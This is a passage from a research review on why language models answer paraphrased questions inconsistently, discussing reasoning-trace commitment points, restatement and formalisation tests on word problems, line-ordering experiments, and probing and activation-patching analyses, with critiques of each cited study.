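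Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence for three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model). The questions came from two mathematics sets, a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The researchers defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that produced the largest single rise in the model's confidence in its forced answer. In the table, that sentence raises confidence from 55% to 93%.

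For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled abruptly. The boundary fell 43% to 68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the benchmark, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's. If early choices of method cause flips, they must do so within a much smaller share of the trace in Gemma than in gpt-oss-20b.

These positions come from a selected group of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped any question that the model got right without a trace, and any trace over which its confidence in the right answer rose by less than 50 percentage points. The remaining traces all end with the model at least 50% confident in the right answer. This selection makes a sharp rise easier to find, and it excludes traces that settle on a wrong answer, which matter most for correct-to-wrong flips.

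Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a 2025 mathematics competition, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50%, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it. They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer.

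That is too strong, because changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs. The model could also still use the earlier working when the researchers changed the later numbers, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, including any checks that might have caught the mistake.

Temporary answers tended to recur when the model answered the same question again. In the median pair of gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, 71% of the distinct temporary answers appeared in both. The question seems to make certain wrong answers more likely. A rewording might change which ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

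In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions and kept those that the models could answer without a trace. They cut off each trace at every tenth of its length, made the model answer with a single letter, and recorded the probability of each option. On GPQA Diamond, the five models (three from the Qwen3 family and two from gpt-oss) scored between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with the full trace. Accuracy rose fastest after the 60% mark.

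The content of the trace produced most of these gains. Across both benchmarks, the full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and a trace from a different question changed it by −18 to +3 points. Shuffling the tokens of the original trace reduced the gain to at most 11 points.

However, 7% to 11% of the forced answers on GPQA Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro were right with no trace and wrong with the full one. Many of the apparent losses on GPQA Diamond could be lucky guesses that the reasoning replaced, because the benchmark has four options and a model that knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time. If the models either knew an answer or guessed evenly, guesses would account for roughly 45% to 75% of their right answers with no trace.

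Forcing a model to answer can also introduce errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially between the 90% mark and the end of the trace. Ballon and colleagues attributed the fall to the 27% of its traces that contained a boxed answer, which pushed the model toward the letter A when they forced a reply. The forced answers changed because of this formatting habit, not necessarily because the reasoning had gone wrong.

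### Whether the answer forms before the trace

The choice of method matters much less if the model has already settled on an answer before it starts to write. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that models often do this. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms and judge whether a statement about sports was plausible, whether behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

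The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer before it began reasoning. Each probe used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the last token before the reasoning. The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgments and mostly above 0.9 on sports, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

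Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis in cases where the model had been right. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. However, each combination had only 50 cases, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The results for logical deduction are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. Gemma 2 9B scored 89.6% with reasoning and 65.4% without it, so without reasoning it must have missed at least 27% of the questions it got right with reasoning. The prompts for the two tests differed, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and the small sample could explain the rest.

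A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has decided. If a model is good at spotting implausible statements, any signal of implausibility in its activations will predict its answer. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes probably detect general concepts such as implausibility. They did find that pushing the activations in the probe's direction changed answers more often than pushing them in unrelated directions, so the signal seems to affect the answer. But they applied the push throughout the output, including the answer itself. An early answer also isn't necessarily final. When they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms.

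Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern in addition problems. The experiment used versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from three training stages and 77 problems with four- or six-digit numbers. Each version wrote its own working, and Dalton then gave every partial solution to all three versions and forced each to answer.

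Among solutions that ended correctly, the models could often give the right sum when forced to answer immediately, but the accuracy of forced answers dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. A model stopped in the middle of a calculation may report a partial result. For example, if stopped after "16 − 7 = 9", it might answer 9 instead of 18. Dalton notes that the model may still hold the information needed for the full answer at that point.

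Dalton counted a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer was correct. By this measure, the model had committed by the halfway point in at most 18.8% of runs for any pairing of writer and reader, and by the 80% mark in at most 44.4%.

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | Tasks | When the answer counts as formed | Result |
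|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 1.5B–9B | Yes-or-no questions | A probe can predict it, and removing the reasoning rarely changes it | Before the reasoning on most tasks, but less clearly for logic |
| Scalena and colleagues | Reasoning models, 14B–26B | Mathematics, logic, science | At the largest rise in confidence | 13–23% of the way through for Gemma, 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b |
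| Dalton | Instruction-tuned, 7B | Addition | When every later forced answer is correct | After the 80% mark, or never, in most runs |

Dalton's definition is very strict. If a model had an independent 95% chance of giving the right forced answer at each of the last 20 stops, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. One wrong answer can move the commitment point later, and a run that ends on a wrong answer has no commitment point. Such lapses don't affect the commitment point under the largest-rise definition.

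The tasks matter at least as much. A model can often judge a statement about sports without writing anything, but competition problems usually take several steps. Cox and colleagues found that their probes were weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most. In the one reasoning model they tested, activations predicted answers to some extent, but steering the activations rarely changed the answer. Dalton used the Instruct version of Olmo because the version trained for long reasoning produced outputs too long to manage. We therefore learn little from either study about the traces of reasoning models.

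If a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning trace, most of the answer changes caused by rewording should already appear when the model is forced to answer without a trace. If it settles on its answer during the trace, the two wordings could start with the same forced answer and diverge only later, when the model picks a method or makes a mistake.

In Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase tests on mathematics, reasoning made the Qwen3 models' answers more consistent, which fits the second account better. If the traces had only justified answers that were already fixed, they should have made little difference. On simple yes-or-no judgments, models seem more likely to settle on an answer early, and a paraphrase that changes that early answer could change the final one regardless of the rest of the trace.

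### Recovering from a bad start

An early choice matters less if the model can abandon it. To test this, Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model could continue reasoning, it reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases after receiving the first fifth of the trace, but in only 26% to 50% after receiving four fifths. A longer wrong trace seems harder to recover from, although part of the decline may arise because the questions on which the first model was still wrong late in its trace were harder. When the second model had to answer at once, it was right in only 16% to 34% of cases, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

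Models seem to recover much more easily in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers interrupted the traces of nine reasoning models at five points and made seven kinds of change, including adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times. Most models usually reached the right answer in at least five of the eight runs, and changes near the start of the trace did the most harm.

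The choice of problems probably explains much of the contrast. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, while Ballon and colleagues used only incorrect traces. Questions whose answers change with the wording probably fall between these extremes.

In mathematics, accuracy fell most consistently when a separate model without a reasoning mode reworded the trace so far while keeping its content. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". In the reworded parts, the share was about 7%. The reasoning model picked up this more confident style, and the share stayed near 8% in the sentences it wrote next.

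Rewriting also shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62% on average, and lengthened those of the other two. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt help models detect and correct mistakes, and that removing these expressions therefore makes the reasoning shorter and less accurate. In the egg example, a model that stopped checking would no longer make the correction that had halved the gap between the two wordings.

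The evidence for this explanation is only partial. The rewriting changed the structure and style of the traces as well as the amount of doubt. It may also have dropped useful details, though the researchers compared 100 rewritten traces with the originals to check that the meaning had survived. Adding the word "Wait" after the altered text was a more direct test. On logic problems, this raised the share of traces that recovered from an early rewrite by 3 percentage points, compared with about 20 for an early switch to an unrelated topic. If missing doubt caused most of the damage from rewriting, prompting for doubt should perhaps have helped more, but recovery rates were already high, so they had little room to rise.

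These experiments reworded the trace, not the question. A question in a brisk, confident tone might also lead the model to check its work less often. To test this, an experimenter could run the same question several times with and without that tone and compare the share of sentences in the traces that express doubt. They could then see whether the model also leaves more errors uncorrected under the wording with fewer checks.

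## Testing whether the model understood the reworded question

To tell whether a model misread the reworded question, changed its method, or made a mistake in its working, an experimenter needs a test of understanding that doesn't rely on the final answer alone.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a distinction from research on human reasoning. Reasoning to an interpretation means working out what the problem is, and reasoning from an interpretation means drawing conclusions from it. For a word problem, an interpretation consists of the quantities, the relations between them and what the question asks for. In this sense, a model has understood two paraphrases if it recovers the same interpretation from both.

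In the egg problem, the quantities are 16, 3 and 4 eggs and a price of $2. The relation is that Janet sells the eggs left after breakfast and baking, and the target is her daily earnings in dollars. If a model treats the 3 and 4 eggs as the ones for sale, it has the quantities and target right but the relation wrong.

### Three tests on the egg problem

In a restatement test, the experimenter gives the model one wording of the problem in a fresh conversation and asks it to list the quantities, explain how they are related and identify the quantity to be found, without solving the problem. A person or a judge model then checks the response against a key. A model could pass by copying phrases such as "all but the 3 she eats for breakfast" from the problem, so the experimenter should also ask something that can't be answered by copying, such as whether Janet sells the eggs she bakes with.

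In a formalisation test, the model writes an equation or a short program, and software computes the result, so the model's arithmetic errors can't affect the score. The correct expression for the eggs is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and the misreading gives (3 + 4) × 2. *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models* separates writing the equation from doing the arithmetic by scoring both the value that a program computes from the model's equation and the value that the model calculates itself. Testing several sets of numbers is safer because a misread equation can give the right answer by coincidence, as it would if Janet collected 14 eggs instead of 16 and had 7 left to sell.

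In a bare-calculation test, the experimenter removes the story and asks the model for the value of (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) used an algebra program to turn questions from GSM8K and a Brazilian university entrance exam into purely mathematical versions.

Suppose a model answers wording A correctly and wording B wrongly. The three tests on wording B might come out in any of these ways:

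| Final answer | Restatement | Equation | Bare calculation | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Janet sells the 3 and the 4 | (3 + 4) × 2 | 18 | Reading |
| 25 | Correct | 16 × 2 − 3 − 4 | 18 | Turning the story into mathematics |
| 20 | Correct | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 20 | Calculation |
| 20 | Correct | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 18 | Unclear |

In the last row, the model can do each part separately but failed on the whole problem. It may have made a random error or read the question differently when it tried to solve the problem.

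The experimenter should run the restatement and formalisation tests more than once on each wording, because a model can also fail them by chance. The bare calculation needs only one version, since its text is the same for both wordings. Weak arithmetic therefore can't explain excess disagreement by itself. It makes the model's answers less reliable on both wordings, so its effect is part of the repeat baseline. It adds to the excess only if the wordings lead the model to different calculations, such as counting eggs first or money first.

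### Setting up the problem and calculating the answer

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models fail at formalisation and at calculation. It tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, none of which has a reasoning mode, on four forms of each problem.

| Form | Question | Correct response |
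|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Numerical abstraction | The same question, with a request for the expression only | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic abstraction | Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |
| Arithmetic computation | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |

In the main comparison, the models were told to answer without showing any working. On GSM8K, where problems take two to eight steps, the models made fewer errors on both kinds of expression than on the bare calculation. The table gives error rates for three of the models.

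| Model | Original | Bare calculation | Symbolic expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | at least 64.8% | at least 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | at least 68.5% | at least 60.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | at least 59.7% | at least 58.2% | 23.2% |

The minimums follow from another of Cheng and colleagues' results. Letting Llama-3-8B write out its working raised its score on the original questions by 64.8 points, so without working it must have got at least 64.8% of them wrong. Written working mostly helped the models calculate. Averaged over four models, it added 62.8 points on the original questions and 58.7 on the bare calculations, but only 17.6 on numerical expressions and 6.7 on symbolic ones.

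Models are sometimes better at arithmetic than at writing the expression to be calculated. On SVAMP, a set of one-step problems that sometimes include irrelevant numbers, even the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well on the bare calculation, often better than on the expressions. Calculating seems to become the harder part when a model has to carry out several operations at once without writing anything down. Reasoning models do write out their steps, so these error rates are probably a poor guide to how they perform. Cheng and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, but only on problems with one or two steps, again without letting the models write out their work.

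The symbolic scores may be slightly too high. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each expression matched the reference, and it agreed with the researchers on 94% of 120 samples. However, one example in its grading instructions wrongly treats xz(1 − y)/100 and xz − xyz/100 as equal, although the first divides the whole product by 100 and the second divides only the xyz term. GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake on one of the samples that Cheng and colleagues published.

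On harder problems, setting up the mathematics seems to be the main obstacle. *From Abstract to Contextual* put competition problems into realistic stories without making the reasoning more complex, and tested 61 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points for both open and proprietary models, mostly because the models formulated the problem incorrectly. But adding a story changes a question far more than paraphrasing it does, and Cheng and colleagues didn't paraphrase their questions at all. Together the studies show that either skill can fail, but they don't show which one fails when only the wording changes.

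### Changing the order or changing the words

Jiang and Zhai tested rewording directly with problems about people standing in a line. For a line of n people, the prompt contains n − 1 statements in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reordering the statements leaves each sentence intact. Rewording swaps the names and uses the opposite relation, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", which means the same thing.

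They ran 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting and produced no reasoning tokens, and GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode. The table shows accuracy on the changed version and, after the slash, the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both versions.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original sent again) | 93.4% / 96.4% | 95.0% / 93.7% |
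| Statements reordered | 93.2% / 92.6% | 93.6% / 91.1% |
| 25% of statements reworded | 92.6% / 91.3% | 89.3% / 87.8% |
| 50% reworded | 90.3% / 89.9% | 84.8% / 85.5% |
| 75% reworded | 90.5% / 90.1% | 86.1% / 86.1% |
| All reworded | 84.1% / 80.2% | 82.4% / 81.4% |
| All reworded and reordered | 84.1% / 79.7% | 82.9% / 81.2% |

Reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points compared with sending the original again. Rewording every statement lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. Reordering still changed some individual answers. GPT-4.1's agreement with its first answer fell from 96.4% to 92.6%, while its accuracy barely changed.

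Each person at an end of the line appears in only one statement, so a model can answer by finding that statement and reading it correctly. Reordering moves the statement but lowers accuracy only a little, while rewording leaves it in place and lowers accuracy much more. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in handling "behind" when the question asks about "in front of". GPT-4.1 can convert one relation to the other, but does so less reliably in a long prompt. With four people in the line, it scored 98.5% on the original prompts and 98.0% on partly reworded ones, but with 1,024 people the scores were 77.5% and 68.5%. Jiang and Zhai caution that such results can't show whether the fault lies in reading, finding the right statement or inference.

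The published sample prompt contains a faulty paraphrase. It puts Mark behind both Charles and Donna, which breaks the line in two, so the prompt no longer determines whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The intended statement must have been "Donna is behind Mark". Such errors can't have been common in the fully reworded prompts. If the software had changed the relation without swapping the names, it would have reversed the whole line, and accuracy would have fallen far below 50%.

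### Equal accuracy with different answers

Jiang and Zhai sort each pair by whether the model was right on both versions (R), wrong on both (D) or right on exactly one (U), to show differences that mean accuracy hides. The three shares add up to 1, and the mean accuracy over the two versions is R + U/2.

GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the reworded ones. Those two scores alone are consistent with any R from 42% to 70%, and so with any U from 58% down to 2%. The measured values were R = 54.6%, D = 12.6% and U = 32.9%. Out of 1,800 pairs, 278 went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, so the changes nearly canceled out in the overall scores.

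Most of this instability was variation between runs, not an effect of the wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the identical prompt twice, its answers differed 24.9% of the time, about three quarters of the rate at which they differed between the original and reworded prompts. The gap between the two rates was 8 points, and it ranged from 5.9 to 11.1 points across the six models in the main test. The baseline comes only from repeats of the original prompt. If rewording made the models more uncertain, a baseline that also included repeats of the reworded prompt would be higher and the gap smaller.

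In a second task, the models applied logical rules in two forms, one with the conditions before the conclusion and one with the conclusion first. For each of eight models, average accuracy on the two forms differed by less than 2 points, but in 18% to 32% of pairs the model got one form right and the other wrong. Jiang and Zhai didn't repeat identical prompts for this task, so it isn't clear how many of those differences came from the rewording.

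### The same test with reasoning on

Reasoning removed nearly all the excess disagreement from rewording on the line problems. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to an original and its rewording 79.2% of the time, compared with 90.3% for two runs of the original. At the medium reasoning setting, the figures were 98.4% and 98.8%, so the excess fell from 11.1 points to 0.4. The model also used about two thirds more reasoning tokens on the reworded prompts at the medium and high settings. Some of the effect of rewording may therefore be a longer reasoning trace instead of a wrong answer.

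The prompts in this comparison may have been easier than those in the main test, because the reworded statements always described the same end of the line. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% on these versions but 74.9% when the reworded statements could fall anywhere. Jiang and Zhai also tried lines of 2,048 people with the rewording scattered at random. At the high reasoning setting, the model scored 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on the reworded ones, and no responses were cut off. Both versions were equally long, so length alone can't explain the gap.

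Qwen3.5-27B's main problem was failing to finish its responses. With reasoning on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, it got at least 99.6% of its completed answers right on both the original and the reworded questions. With unfinished responses counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the rewordings, which implies that it ran out of tokens on about 13% and 21% of them, respectively.

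### Opposites, leading questions and difficult sentences

The effect of rewording depends heavily on what changes. Jiang and Zhai also replaced statements with negative ones, such as "Amy is not behind Bob". With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer 81.8% of the time when they repeated the original prompt, 75.2% after ordinary rewording, and 60.2% after negation. GPT-5's agreement fell less, from 97.0% with the repeated prompt to 92.9% after ordinary rewording and 90.0% after negation.

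Invented words test reading more cleanly because a model can't have learned their meaning in training. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", where the grammar makes it obvious that the phrases are opposites. With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", its accuracy on the reworded prompts was 54.6%, even though the prompt stated that they were opposites. The model could state or copy such a rule and still fail to apply it throughout a problem.

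Models can also flip on yes-or-no questions because they favor one of the answers. On lines that ran from left to right, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. Rewording the statements raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 83.8%. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) compared synonyms, antonyms and two strengths of wording that invited agreement. Many models said "yes" more often when the question invited agreement, and antonyms caused particular trouble. Replacing a word with its opposite can reverse the correct answer, as when "Is 9 odd?" becomes "Is 9 even?". A model that leans toward "yes" might answer "yes" to both without misreading either.

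Complicated sentences could also cause misreadings. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) scored questions with a measure based on Dependency Locality Theory, which attributes the difficulty of processing a sentence to how far apart related words are and how many grammatical expectations a reader has to keep in mind. For all five models they tested on GSM8K, the questions the model got wrong had a higher average score than those it got right. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 29.0 for wrong answers and 23.9 for right ones.

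But the measure mainly reflects how many nouns, names, numbers and verbs a question contains. Williamson and colleagues scaled the other two terms for length but left this count as a raw total. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" contains five such words, which add 5 points, while the other two terms add little. Longer questions often need more steps, so the models may have failed because the mathematics was harder.

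Williamson and colleagues then had a model reword each failed question to follow the sentence structure of a similar question that the original model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, the models solved 13% to 32% of the questions they had previously failed. This is promising, but the experiment couldn't show whether rewording also causes models to fail questions they had answered correctly, because the researchers reworded only the failed ones. They also don't report retrying the failed questions in their original wording, which would have shown how many the models would get right by chance on a second attempt.

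*CogMath*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), includes paraphrase among nine tests covering comprehension, solving and reviewing a solution. In the paraphrase test, one model rewords the problem, another checks the quality of the rewording, and the tested model has to give the original answer. *CogMath* counts a problem as mastered only if the model passes all nine tests. GPT-4 answered 95.4% of GSM8K problems correctly but mastered 67.1%. The second figure depends heavily on the number of tests, just as the share of problems solved on every wording depends on the number of wordings.

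Liu and colleagues found that weak models such as Llama2-13B still struggled with comprehension, while strong ones such as DeepSeek-V2.5 had more trouble with solving. But paraphrase is only one of their four comprehension tests. In another, they scramble the words within each clause and expect the model to call the problem unsolvable. A model that works out the original question and answers it correctly fails that test, although it has arguably read the text very well.

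### What training on programs didn't change

If models can learn to recover the same structure from different versions of a problem, training on formalisation should help. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems paired with Python programs, then tested them on versions with different numbers. Changing the numbers creates new problems rather than paraphrases, but the correct program should stay the same apart from its inputs.

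Training made the results more consistent. Out of 1,121 problems, the number on which Llama got the original right but at least one variant wrong fell from 431 to 212. But the gap between its accuracy on the originals and on the variants barely narrowed, from 14.4 points to 13.7, and the number of problems it got wrong in every version rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models became more consistent by learning to fail in the same way each time.

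That conclusion is too strong, because Llama's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.2% on the originals and from 69.2% to 74.6% on the variants. The two main figures also use different scoring rules. The count that fell from 431 to 212 was scored with an allowance for rounding, such as the need to buy a whole number of books, but the accuracy gap wasn't. Without rounding, the count fell by a smaller proportion, from 569 to 348. With rounding, the gap would have narrowed from about 7.6 points to 5.2, if rounding left the scores on the originals unchanged. About 8% of the GSM8K variants also had wrong reference answers, which would widen the gap, though Zhou and colleagues report that removing them made only a modest difference.

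It is clearer that the training helped little beyond writing programs for familiar problems. When Llama reasoned in words instead of writing a program, training only reduced the number of problems where it answered the original correctly and the variant incorrectly from 611 to 584. When it wrote programs for MATH, a set of harder competition problems, that number went from 139 to 141 with one form of the training and to 129 with the other.

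Jiang and Zhai found a similar limit with reinforcement learning, which made a model's answers far more repeatable but left many of them dependent on the wording. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems that didn't use words such as "in front of", then tested it on the lines of people. Its agreement across wordings rose from 57.3% to 73.3%, while its agreement when they repeated the original wording rose from 64.8% to 93.7%. The excess disagreement therefore grew from 7.5 points to 20.4. It was small before training because the model was close to guessing, so rewording could not lower its agreement much.

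### A restatement is also an answer

The main objection to restatement and formalisation tests is that they rely on a piece of text separate from the model's solution. The model may restate the problem correctly but solve it using a different reading, or write a bad equation for a problem it can solve. The request may also make the model read more carefully than usual.

The results from Cheng and colleagues support part of this objection. With written working, Llama-3-8B must have solved at least 64.8% of the original GSM8K questions, because the working raised its score by that many percentage points. Under the same conditions, it wrote a correct symbolic expression for only 56.7%. So it answered at least 8% of the questions correctly despite failing the formalisation test on them. Zhou and colleagues' training results also support the objection, because better programs did little to improve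 the same model's reasoning in words. Writing a program and solving a problem in prose seem to require partly separate skills.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a misreading, especially if the model fails on both wordings. A pass is more useful because if the model restates wording B correctly in 20 out of 20 runs, it can evidently read that wording, and any misreading must come from how it handles the question while solving it. A difference between wordings is also informative, because the request is the same for both. If the model restates wording A correctly every time but wording B only 12 times out of 20, the rewording has made the relations harder to recover, at least when the model has to write them down.

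Wrong answers that match the model's faulty restatements are stronger evidence still that it misread the question. Suppose the faulty restatements of wording B all have Janet selling the 3 and the 4, and the wrong answers are mostly 14. Arithmetic slips would be unlikely to produce 14 so often, so the same misreading probably caused both the restatements and the answers. If the wrong answers are instead a mixture of 16, 20 and 25, the faulty restatements don't explain them.

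Researchers can use probes and activation patching to look for a misreading without asking the model to write anything extra. A restatement in the trace also avoids part of the objection, because the model wrote it during the run being studied and it became input for everything that followed. If a trace begins with the statement that Janet sells 7 eggs and ends with the answer 14, the experimenter can correct that statement and check whether the answer changes.

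## What changes inside the model when the wording changes

Researchers can also compare two wordings without asking the model for extra text, by measuring its internal activity as it processes each one.

### Layers and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. A token's state at a given layer is its list of numbers, or activations, after that layer.

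Each layer adds to the state in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes the result:

state after layer l = state after layer l − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

In the egg problem, attention might carry information about the 3 and the 4 from the question to the point in the trace where the model is about to write a subtraction. After the last layer, the model computes the next token's logits from the latest token's state alone.

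The model makes a pass through all its layers for every token it writes. A change of wording can therefore affect the answer both through the layers within one pass and through the words the model has already written.

### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Cox and colleagues' probes predicted a model's answer, but researchers can also train a probe to detect other information, such as which number the model should subtract. If the probe works on new problems, the model's states contain that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies its target, or fail because the information is stored at another token or in a more complex form.

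The logit lens converts the state after an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as if no layers remained:

p(l) = softmax(W h(l)).

Here h(l) is the state after layer l, W is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer, and softmax is the formula for sampling at a temperature of 1. Li and colleagues' answer-slot measurement used only the model's final output, whereas the lens might rank 14 highest at layer 20 and 18 highest at layer 30. But later layers still process the state, and they may use parts of it that this conversion misses.

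Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state affects a model's answer. Suppose a model answers 18 on wording A and 14 on wording B. The experimenter saves the internal states from the run on A, copies one into the run on B at the same layer and a matching position, and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to 18, the copied state carried enough information to change it.

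Some patches are bound to work. Copying every question state before the first layer replaces wording B with wording A. Copying the last token's state after the last layer always gives the next-token probabilities from A, because the model computes them from that state alone. Patches between these extremes are more informative, but they show where the difference has reached, which may not be where it began.

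Patching also needs a control, because almost any disturbance can change the model's answer when two answers were nearly tied. Copying states from an unrelated problem, or changing random parts of the model, shows how often this happens.

### New names and number formats

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied the logit lens and patching to 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither change is a full paraphrase. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, using greedy decoding. They counted a flip only when the model got the original right and the changed version wrong.

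| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips with new number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips in all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Average layer of first divergence, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average layer of first divergence, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips reversed by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
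| Flips reversed by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

These flip rates are surprisingly high for such small changes. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B lost only 6.4 points of average accuracy on much freer rewordings of GSM8K. The two measures differ, since changes from wrong to right can offset flips in an average. Grading may also have contributed to the high flip rates. Han and colleagues told the models to put the answer after four hash signs. A question that mentions "5 dollars" might lead a model to write "18 dollars" there, and a strict grading program could reject it. They don't report repeat runs or a second method of grading.

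In the table, the first divergence is the earliest layer at which the logit lens gives a different most likely token for the two versions of the question. It was about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in other pairs, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Using this layer to distinguish flipped pairs from the others gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing.

Han and colleagues also measured how the difference between the two sets of probabilities changed across layers. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layers, after the two sets first diverge, at which the difference increases. It was higher for flipped pairs in all three models, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.68. In Mistral, the average difference was about 1.7 times as large in flipped pairs as in stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. A large ratio at the last layer is to be expected,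 because the flipped pairs were selected for having different outcomes.

The researchers patched the first 60 flips from each model by copying states from the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed. They call Llama's failures localized because the patch often worked, Mistral's distributed because it rarely worked, and Qwen's entangled because it never worked and the MLP blocks seemed to matter more than attention.

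In another test, Han and colleagues set the output of one MLP block at a time to zero. For 29 of Qwen's 60 flips, at least one of these deletions restored the right answer. It is odd that deleting a block worked in nearly half the cases when copying states from the correct run worked in none. Some deletions may have worked only by disturbing a near-tie between answers. If each deletion had an independent 2% chance of fixing the answer by luck, at least one of the deletions across Qwen's 28 layers would succeed in about 43% of cases. Han and colleagues report no random control that would rule this out.

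Patching may also have failed because the token positions in the two texts didn't match. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can alter the number of tokens, which shifts every later token, and the researchers don't explain how they lined up the two texts.

They then tried to repair the flips by retraining a few layers or by adding to the states a fixed vector calculated from the average difference between original and changed problems. The best repair reversed 27 of 222 flips in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. They conclude that localized failures are easier to fix, but each category contains only one model, and the gap between Llama and Qwen could be due to chance. Even in Llama, the best repair reversed 12% of flips, while patching reversed 72%. However, patching uses the saved state from the correct version of the same problem, which a general repair doesn't have.

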